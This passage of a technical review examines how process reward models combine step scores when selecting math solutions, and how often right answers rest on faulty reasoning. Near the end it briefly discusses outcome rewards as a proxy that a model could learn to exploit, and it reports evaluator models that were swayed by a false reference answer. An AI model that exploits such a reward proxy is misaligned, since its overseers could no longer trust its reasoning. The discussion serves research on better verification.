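The released 7B PRM ranks first among these ten under all three rules, but its lead over the runner-up is 2.6 points with the product, 1.5 with the minimum and 0.5 with the final step. The product is the best rule for this PRM but for only two of the other nine. The remaining seven would gain 0.3 to 1.1 points from a different rule. If every PRM used its own best rule, the released PRM would still rank first, but its lead would be 1.9 points, so the main results overstate its advantage.

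Results for the two Eurus models depend most on the rule, with gaps of about four points between using the minimum step score and using the final one. These models are implicit PRMs, which derive step scores from a model trained only on final answers. In this method, a step's score usually measures what that step adds to the solution's total. The last step's score would then leave out the earlier steps, which may explain why selecting solutions by it works so badly.

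### Does the final step suit Monte Carlo scorers?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the final-step rule suits PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum suit PRMs trained on human or model-judged labels. The claim about Monte Carlo labels agrees with the theory of success scores, but the team's figures give it little support.

Four of the eleven PRMs learned from Monte Carlo labels that no model judge had filtered. Each has separate averages for two generators on the English and Chinese benchmarks, which makes 16 comparisons. The final-step rule ranks first in two of them, both with Qwen-Math-Shepherd. It ranks last for all four PRMs with the smaller generator on the Chinese benchmarks.

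The evidence for the second half of the claim is stronger. For Qwen-PRM800K, the product or the minimum scores highest in three of four comparisons. The exception is the larger generator on the Chinese benchmarks, where the final step reaches 83.3% and the other two rules about 82.4%. For the two PRMs the team released, the final step never leads by more than a rounding error. The appendix doesn't include a PRM trained only on a model's judgments, so it doesn't test that part of the claim.

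Counting wins may be too strict a test, because something unrelated to the training labels could be lowering the final-step rule's scores for every PRM. The obvious candidate is MMLU STEM. On this benchmark, the final step does worse than the product for ten of the eleven PRMs with each generator, by an average of 3.1 points with the smaller generator and 5.4 with the larger. The gap is largest for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B with the larger generator, where the final step reaches 67.1% and the product 83.4%.

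Removing MMLU STEM from the averages changes the result for the four Monte Carlo PRMs:

| Average over the four Monte Carlo PRMs | Final step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B generator, all seven benchmarks | 64.1% | **64.4%** | 64.1% |
| 7B generator, without MMLU STEM | **63.8%** | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| 72B generator, all seven benchmarks | 67.9% | **69.1%** | 68.2% |
| 72B generator, without MMLU STEM | **67.1%** | 67.0% | 66.8% |

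On the six mathematics benchmarks, the final-step rule scores highest with both generators, though only by 0.3 and 0.1 points. The best rule still varies by PRM. With the smaller generator, the final-step rule now leads for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B as well as for Qwen-Math-Shepherd, but it remains 1.2 points behind the product rule for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B.

A fairer test compares two PRMs that differ mainly in their labels. The team trained both from the same language model, Qwen-Math-Shepherd on Monte Carlo labels and Qwen-PRM800K on human labels. With the smaller generator, the final step beats the product by 1.1 points for Qwen-Math-Shepherd and loses by 0.3 for Qwen-PRM800K. That difference of 1.4 points is in the direction the theory predicts. With the larger generator the difference is 0.6 points, and leaving out MMLU STEM barely changes either figure. On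 the Chinese benchmarks the difference is about 0.1 points with each generator. The source of the labels seems to affect which rule works best, but the effect is too small and uneven to decide which rule to use for every Monte Carlo PRM.

### Why multiple-choice questions might hurt the final-step rule

The drop on MMLU STEM can't be due only to what the step scores mean, because it also affects PRMs trained on human labels. For Qwen-PRM800K with the smaller generator, using the final step's score gives 68.1%, while using the product of the step scores gives 70.9%.

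The last line of a multiple-choice solution matches a result to a letter, as in "so the answer is (C)", whereas most of the solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd end in a number or an expression. A PRM trained on such solutions may score this last line inaccurately even if it scores the preceding calculation accurately. The final-step rule uses only the last line's score, while the product and the minimum also use the scores from the calculation.

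A PRM might also give higher scores to solutions that end in a value than to those that end in a letter. If the grading program checks for a letter, it would mark these solutions wrong even when the value is right. This could produce a very large loss like the RLHFlow model's. Researchers could check by counting how many of the selected solutions end in a letter.

Guessing also makes it harder to select among solutions to multiple-choice questions. With four options, a solution with faulty reasoning has about a one-in-four chance of reaching the right letter, and eight random guesses include the right letter 90% of the time. On MMLU STEM, pass@8 with the smaller generator is 90.5%, but majority vote reaches only 73.8%. This is the largest gap on any of the seven benchmarks, so the choice of rule can raise or lower accuracy more here than on the other six.

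The Chinese results fit this account only partly. The GaoKao questions, which come from university entrance exams, include a multiple-choice set. With the smaller generator, using the final step's score does worse than using the product of the step scores on GaoKao for eight of the eleven PRMs, but it does at least as well in 18 of 22 comparisons on the other two Chinese benchmarks. With the larger generator, the final step does better than the product on GaoKao for five PRMs, worse for five and equally well for one.

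Zeng and colleagues tested rules for combining step scores on 2,059 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with 128 candidate solutions per question. They scored the steps with VersaPRM, a PRM trained for such questions. The minimum step score did better overall than the average or the final step's score, in both best-of-N selection and weighted voting. They show this result only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

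A likely reason the final-step rule lost is that VersaPRM's labels stop at the first bad step, which leaves the last step of most faulty solutions without a training target. An unfamiliar last line can't explain the loss, because the training solutions end with a sentence that gives an answer letter.

Zeng and colleagues then used the minimum for every PRM in their main comparison, including several built for mathematics. With 16 candidates per question, a weighted vote with VersaPRM beat majority vote by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best mathematics PRMs and 0.4 for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B. The minimum may understate how well this last PRM performs. In the Qwen team's MMLU STEM results, it scored lower with the minimum than with the product, by 1.7 points with the smaller generator and 9.8 with the larger. Those results are for best-of-8 selection, however, and the gaps between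 rules are usually smaller with voting. VersaPRM's lead is probably real, but testing each mathematics PRM with the product as well would make the evidence for it stronger.

### The same PRMs in two papers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares the final step's score with the product of all step scores, using a PRM trained without human labels. The team sampled eight solutions per problem from each of four generators on three benchmarks, and repeated this with three random seeds. The final-step rule averaged 0.2 points higher. Nearly all of this gap came from the smallest Llama generator, where the final step averaged 24.7% and the product 23.7%. Across the 12 combinations of generator and benchmark, the final step did better in six, the product did better in five, and they tied in one. The paper calls the final step marginally better, but it is more accurate to call the two rules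 tied.

This PRM is trained on a language model's judgments of where the first error occurs, which would normally favor taking the product of the step scores. However, the language model was prompted to treat every step after an error as incorrect too. If the PRM learned this convention, its last score would estimate whether the whole solution is error-free, so using the final step's score would be a good choice.

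The team then used the final step's score for all its experiments on choosing between solutions, including a comparison with eight publicly available PRMs. The Qwen team also tested several of these PRMs, with the same generator and number of candidates. The next table compares the two papers' averages over MATH problems, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| PRM | Qwen paper, product | Qwen paper, final step | Unsupervised-PRM paper, final step |
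|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | **59.4%** | 57.2% | 60.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 56.4% | **58.1%** | **60.8%** |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 54.6% | 55.7% | 60.4% |

The absolute figures aren't comparable between the papers, because each team drew its own samples and the second used a 500-problem subset of MATH. The rankings are more informative. The Qwen PRM leads by 3.0 points under the product rule, but under the final-step rule the three PRMs rank in the same order in both papers, with Skywork's first.

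The rule accounts for only some of the disagreement. In the first paper, the Qwen PRM's advantage over Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B falls from 4.8 points under the product to 1.6 under the final-step rule, which is still above the 0.2 in the second paper.

The unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% in this comparison, and the paper concludes that it is competitive with PRMs trained on labels. That conclusion holds under the final-step rule. But in the Qwen team's data, switching from the final step to the product raises the Qwen PRM's average on these benchmarks by 2.2 points. If the Qwen PRM gained a similar amount on the new samples, the unsupervised PRM would be well behind it.

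### When compared models use different rules

Changing the PRM and the rule together makes it impossible to say which of them produced a gain. The test of LCA in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* is a clear example. These are the scorers' best-of-N accuracies on 500 MATH problems, averaged over three generators and three values of N, with the rule each scorer used:

| Scorer | Rule | Average | Average with the Qwen generator |
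|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | product | **55.2%** | **70.6%** |
| SCAN | product | 54.2% | 68.6% |
| Math-Shepherd | product | 53.8% | 68.8% |
| PQM | minimum | 52.0% | 70.3% |
| ImplicitPRM | minimum | 49.6% | 69.3% |
| OmegaPRM | minimum | 46.1% | 67.5% |

Overall, the three scorers that use the product rank above the three that use the minimum. This doesn't prove that the minimum caused the lower scores. With the Qwen generator, PQM and ImplicitPRM, which use the minimum, both beat SCAN and Math-Shepherd, which use the product. In the Qwen team's tests, the minimum also worked better than the product for the Eurus models, which are implicit PRMs too. Because LCA and PQM use different rules, the scores don't show how much of LCA's 3.2-point lead over PQM comes from its training. LCA's 1.0-point lead over SCAN is easier to interpret because both use the product.

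Using a different rule for each scorer can make sense if the developers recommend one, because the comparison then shows how well the scorers work as intended. Using the same rule for all of them shows how well they work for a user committed to that rule. Both comparisons are useful, and researchers can report both because they use the same step scores.

Applying the same rule to two methods can still favor one of them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the minimum step score for both ordinary PRMs and BiPRM, which also reads each solution backwards. BiPRM did better by 3.3 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the underlying language model. All the PRMs learned from Monte Carlo labels, so the minimum can penalize a solution for an ordinary PRM's low early scores, whereas BiPRM's early scores already reflect the later steps.

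The fairest rule for the ordinary PRM might therefore be to use the final step's score. But the paper compared rules only for BiPRM and didn't include that one. BiPRM's gain over the ordinary PRM is much larger than the differences between most of the rules compared, so a better rule for the ordinary PRM would probably reduce the gain but not eliminate it.

### Choosing the rule on test data

Trying several rules on a benchmark and reporting the best one inflates the result, because the best score is partly due to luck. The inflation is modest with three rules and seven benchmarks. If the three rules are equally good and the difference between any two has a standard error of 0.44 points, picking the highest average adds about a quarter of a point. This is small compared with the released Qwen PRM's gain over majority vote, but larger than many of the differences between PRMs.

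The unsupervised-PRM team chose to use the final step's score based on the same benchmarks as its main results. This can have made little difference, because the two rules performed so similarly. Zeng and colleagues likewise chose their rule, the minimum step score, on the questions used for their main comparison, but nobody can estimate the effect of that choice without numbers for the other rules.

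A more serious problem is that the best rule in one setting may not be the best in another. Only five of the eleven PRMs in the Qwen tests have the same best rule with both generators on the English benchmarks, and a sixth is practically tied. Someone who chose the final step for Skywork-PRM-7B based on tests with the smaller generator would lose 1.5 points by using it with the larger one. The best rule may also change between benchmarks. With the smaller generator, the final step is this PRM's best rule by 1.2 points on the six mathematics benchmarks, but it is 2.4 points worse than the product on MMLU STEM.

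The rule should be chosen using problems that are not in the test but resemble those the system will face, with solutions from the same generator. A claim that a rule works in general should be tested on generators and benchmarks that were not used to choose the rule.

The same caution applies to settings other than the rule. The LCA team tried 20 training temperatures and kept the one that did best on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The paper discloses this selection, which did not use the other three parts. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LCA's lead over PQM in average F1 score is about 2.0 points across all four parts, but about 1.0 across the three not used for selection.

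### How large a difference has to be

The averages in the Qwen tests weight each benchmark equally, which makes them noisier than one would expect from the total number of problems. Minerva Math has 272 problems, GaoKao 2023 En has 385 and OlympiadBench has 675, while each of the other four benchmarks has more than a thousand.

If two rules differ in outcome on 10% of the problems in each benchmark, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.44 points and a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. If they differ on 5%, the interval is ±0.6 points. The three smallest benchmarks contribute more than 80% of the variance.

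By this standard, the 1.5-point gap between the product and the final step for the released PRM is unlikely to be chance, though about a third of it comes from ten problems in Minerva Math. For Qwen-Math-Shepherd, the final step's 1.1-point lead over the product is also fairly convincing, but its 0.5-point lead over the minimum is not. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B's 0.1-point lead over Skywork-PRM-7B under the product is effectively a tie. Skywork clearly wins under the final-step rule, so calling the change a "reversal" is a slight overstatement.

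These intervals account for the choice of problems but not for random variation in sampling the eight solutions. New samples would give somewhat different averages, and repeating the experiment with several seeds, as the unsupervised-PRM team did, shows how much they vary.

A very small benchmark can even change which method scores higher on average. The Qwen team also tested its PRMs with 64 candidates per problem on six benchmarks. The released 7B PRM averaged 56.1%, just below the 56.3% of majority vote. On one of the six, a set of 40 problems from the AMC competitions, majority vote solved 31 and the PRM's selections solved 27. On the other five, the PRM averaged 1.7 points higher than majority vote.

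### What a report should state

Most of this uncertainty would disappear if papers reported a few more details, almost none of which require new experiments:

- The rule as a formula, with an explanation of what a step score means, how the authors split solutions into steps and whether the line with the final answer counts as a step.
- The rule used for each compared model, with a reason for any difference.
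- The data on which the authors chose the rule, and the other rules they tried.
- Accuracy under at least the final step, the product and the minimum, for each benchmark separately. The PRM has already produced the step scores, so this takes only a few lines of code.
- Majority vote and pass@N on the same candidates.
- The number of problems that each of two compared methods solved and the other missed.

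Publishing the step scores themselves, with each candidate's final answer and whether it is correct, is better still. Anyone could then apply a rule the paper doesn't cover, compare two PRMs problem by problem, or leave out a benchmark, without rerunning the generator or the PRM.

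## Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A solution can contain two mistakes that cancel out, or rely on a formula that happens to fit, and still end with the right number. The final answer and the reasoning therefore need to be judged separately, and best-of-N accuracy measures only whether the answer is right. A PRM that gives such a solution a low score has judged the reasoning correctly, but if best-of-N then returns a candidate with a wrong answer, the benchmark counts it as a failure. The rule for combining step scores that gives the highest best-of-N accuracy may thus be the wrong one for checking reasoning.

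### How common the problem is

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, gives the clearest figures on right answers reached by faulty reasoning. The team collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open language models to problems from four datasets. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. The team kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed, which removed about 30%. Half of the remaining solutions have right final answers.

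| Source of problems | Solutions with right answers | Of these, with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The share rose with difficulty for all the generators, so a few weak models can't account for the rise. Part of it may come from counting missing conditions and justifications as errors. Solutions to harder problems need more justification, so there is more to leave out.

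In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition of error that includes false claims but not omitted proofs. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far stronger than the models in ProcessBench. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

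A right answer reached by faulty reasoning can make best-of-N misjudge a good PRM only if the pool has no sound solution. Otherwise, a PRM that judges reasoning perfectly picks a sound solution, and the benchmark counts a success. At the Omni-MATH rate, a candidate with the right answer has flawed reasoning 52% of the time, and three such candidates are all flawed 14% of the time if their errors are independent. At the GSM8K rate, a single candidate with the right answer is flawed only 3.5% of the time. Best-of-N therefore misjudges a good PRM mainly on hard problems that the generator rarely solves.

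### What PRMs catch

ProcessBench converts a PRM's scores into a pass or fail for each step and takes the first failing step as the predicted error. If every step passes, the prediction is "no error". The F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions whose error is correctly located and b is the share of sound solutions that pass. On Omni-MATH, Qwen-Math-Shepherd located 4.0% of errors and passed 95.0% of sound solutions. Its F1 score is 7.7, compared with an ordinary average of 49.5, which reflects that a PRM that passes almost everything is of little use for finding errors.

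Zhang and colleagues examined the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. On average, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in 13.9% of them, and the team's own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 53.9%. The team released two of the PRMs it tested, and none of the other nine exceeded 38.2%. These averages weight ProcessBench's four parts equally, although GSM8K contributes only seven of the solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B located four of those seven errors, which raised its average to 27.8%, compared with 16.5% over all 521 solutions.

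The right answers may have caused these PRMs to miss the errors. The next table tests this by comparing how often each PRM located the error in faulty solutions with right answers and in those with wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published percentages.

| PRM | MATH, wrong answer | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
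| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-PRM800K | 47.6% | 50.0% | 30.6% | 28.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.0% | 26.6% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 19.0% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-Math-Shepherd | 20.6% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1.2% |

On the MATH problems, the last three PRMs located fewer errors when the final answer was right. This is expected for the two Math-Shepherd models, because Monte Carlo labels accept a wrong step if completions from it still reach the right answer. The first two PRMs, whose labels come from people or had to agree with a model judge, show no such gap on MATH, though the Qwen team's PRM has one of about ten points on OlympiadBench. On Omni-MATH, the last three located few errors whether the answer was right or wrong, so their main difficulty there is with hard mathematics.

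Best-of-N accuracy hardly reflects these differences. When Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had the highest best-of-8 accuracy (65.9%), followed by those trained on model-judged labels (65.3%) and human labels (64.9%). This reverses their order on ProcessBench, where the human-labelled PRM was well ahead. They conclude that tolerating flawed solutions inflates best-of-N results. A one-point spread is too close to noise to establish that, but it does show that a PRM can be much better at finding errors with almost no change in best-of-8 accuracy.

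### When the lowest score is the last one

When the final step has the lowest score, the minimum gives a solution the same score as the final-step rule. The final step usually contains the answer, so a low minimum then mostly reflects the PRM's score for the answer rather than for the reasoning. In their best-of-8 test, Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for four PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two Eurus models), and much less often for the two PRMs they released.

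The team describes this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome, and attributes it to developers optimizing their PRMs for best-of-N. The measurement is better evidence for the shift than for that cause. A perfect success scorer would give the final step 0 if the answer is wrong and 1 if it is right, so the final step would have the lowest score in every wrong solution and in almost no right one. If the generator is wrong 40% of the time, the final step would have the lowest score in about 40% of solutions, without any optimization for best-of-N. For a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, a high share of solutions with the lowest score on the final step may therefore just mean that the PRM learned what it was trained to predict.

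Taking the minimum step score can't make such a PRM measure whether the reasoning is sound. A researcher can check for the problem by recording which step scores lowest, separately for solutions with right and wrong answers, and then testing whether the minimum still separates sound solutions from flawed ones when the final step is left out.

### Requiring every step to pass

A supervisor often needs a decision on one solution rather than a ranking of several. The threshold rule accepts a solution only if every step score is at least a threshold τ, which is the same as requiring the minimum score to be at least τ.

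When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label training data for small reward models, they counted a solution as correct only if no step had more than a 20% probability of being negative. They trained three series of small models on the same solutions, one using the PRM's step labels, one using its single label for each solution, and one using a check of the final answer. The step labels worked best. The PRM's labels for whole solutions also worked noticeably better than the answer check, even though the test was best-of-500 accuracy, which depends only on final answers. The team attributes this to the many solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the PRM labels as incorrect and an answer check labels as correct. Labelling solutions by their reasoning can thus help a reward model find right answers on new problems.

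A step threshold limits the risk in each step but not the total risk. With the 20% limit, a solution of 20 steps, each with a 19% chance of being wrong, passes. If those chances are conditional on the earlier steps being right, the chance that the whole solution is sound is 0.81²⁰, or 1.5%. A solution with one step at 21% and no risk in the others fails, although it has a 79% chance of being sound.

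If the step scores are calibrated, a supervisor can use a threshold on their product to decide whether to accept a solution. Suppose accepting a flawed solution is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If P is the probability that a solution is sound, the expected loss is 9(1 − P) from accepting it and P from rejecting it, so the supervisor should accept it only if P is above 0.9. In a ten-step solution with equal scores, each score must then be at least about 0.99. A less cautious supervisor would set a lower threshold, which misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms.

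ProcessBench results show that a threshold may not transfer from easy problems to hard ones. The Skywork PRMs output scores with no natural threshold, so Zheng and colleagues chose the one with the best F1 score on GSM8K. At that threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of sound solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench, and the share of errors it located fell from 61.8% to 17.9%. A threshold that is too strict can lower both figures, because a false alarm before the real error also counts as a miss. If a PRM wrongly fails 10% of sound steps, it reaches an error at step 5 without an earlier false alarm only 66% of the time.

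### Letting the answer outrank the steps

A solution score can also use both verdicts and give priority to the answer. In one such formula, a language model marks each step as correct, wrong or correct but trivial, and separately judges the final answer. Let r be the share of correct steps, with trivial steps counting half. The solution score is then:

- 0.5 + 0.5r if the model judges the answer right,
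- 0.6r if it can't verify the answer,
- 0.3r if it judges the answer wrong.

A ten-step solution with one wrong step and an answer judged right scores 0.95, although the threshold rule would reject it. It would still score 0.5 if all ten steps were wrong. A derivation with nine correct steps and a slip in the last line that makes the answer wrong scores at most 0.27. The ranking depends less strictly on the answer when the answer is uncertain, since flawless steps with an unverified answer score 0.6, the same as a right answer with only two of ten steps correct.

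The formula is sensible for choosing an answer, because good steps can't make a wrong answer right. The step scores still rank solutions whose answers the model judges right, so a sound solution beats a flawed one if the pool contains both. But a high score isn't evidence that the reasoning is sound, and the formula depends heavily on the model's judgment of the answer.

### Does knowing the answer help to check the reasoning?

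Yeadon and colleagues tested this on their physics solutions by asking eight language models whether each one contained an error, first without the reference answer and then with it. Unlike a PRM, these models gave one verdict on a whole solution, but the question applies to any scorer that can judge the answer. With the reference answer, average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

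Nearly all of this gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). There were only 24 such solutions, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

A second experiment changed the reference answer and left the solutions alone. When seven models saw a faulty solution's wrong answer presented as correct, they flagged the solution 66 points less often than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they saw no reference answer. They flagged sound solutions 58 points more often when the reference answer was false. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, they placed the supposed error in an intermediate step. A score for an intermediate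 step can therefore reflect a model's judgment of the final answer.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes one evaluator that solved the problem again, confirmed the answer and missed that the steps were scrambled. Another identified the reversed order but excused it and gave full marks.

*BiVerify* (2026) checks a solution in two separate ways. One check tests constraints around the answer. The other extracts the solution's key claims in order and checks whether the answer follows from them. Key claims include claims of completeness, such as having found all solutions to an equation. Once a claim fails, the method no longer treats later ones as reliably supported, much as human labelers stop at the first error.

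### Which verdict a user needs

Someone who needs only a number can reasonably choose the score that best predicts whether the number is right. If that is the final step's score, they can use it alone, even though the process reward model (PRM) then works as an outcome reward model (ORM). Rejecting a right answer because it lacks a justification would only lower accuracy.

A teacher, a referee of a proof or a supervisor of an AI system needs to know whether the reasoning is sound. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding sound steps encourages reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding outcomes relies on a proxy that a model could learn to exploit. Right answers from faulty reasoning are a mild form of this problem, because rewarding the answer also reinforces the faulty reasoning.

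Current PRMs catch only some of the flawed solutions that reach right answers. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 200 of the 241 sound solutions (83.0%). It locates the error in 145 of the 259 flawed solutions with right answers, so it could accept up to 114 flawed ones. Up to 36% of the right-answer solutions it accepts could therefore be flawed, compared with 52% before the check. The true share is probably lower, because the PRM also rejects some flawed solutions by flagging the wrong step.

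There is little direct evidence on which aggregation rule best separates sound solutions from flawed ones. In the closest test, Xia and colleagues used 159 solutions with right answers, and the minimum did modestly better than the geometric mean. ProcessBench would allow a much larger test. It contains 1,700 solutions with right answers, of which 1,179 are sound and 521 are flawed. Researchers could use the same step scores to measure how well the product, the minimum and the final-step rule separate the two groups.
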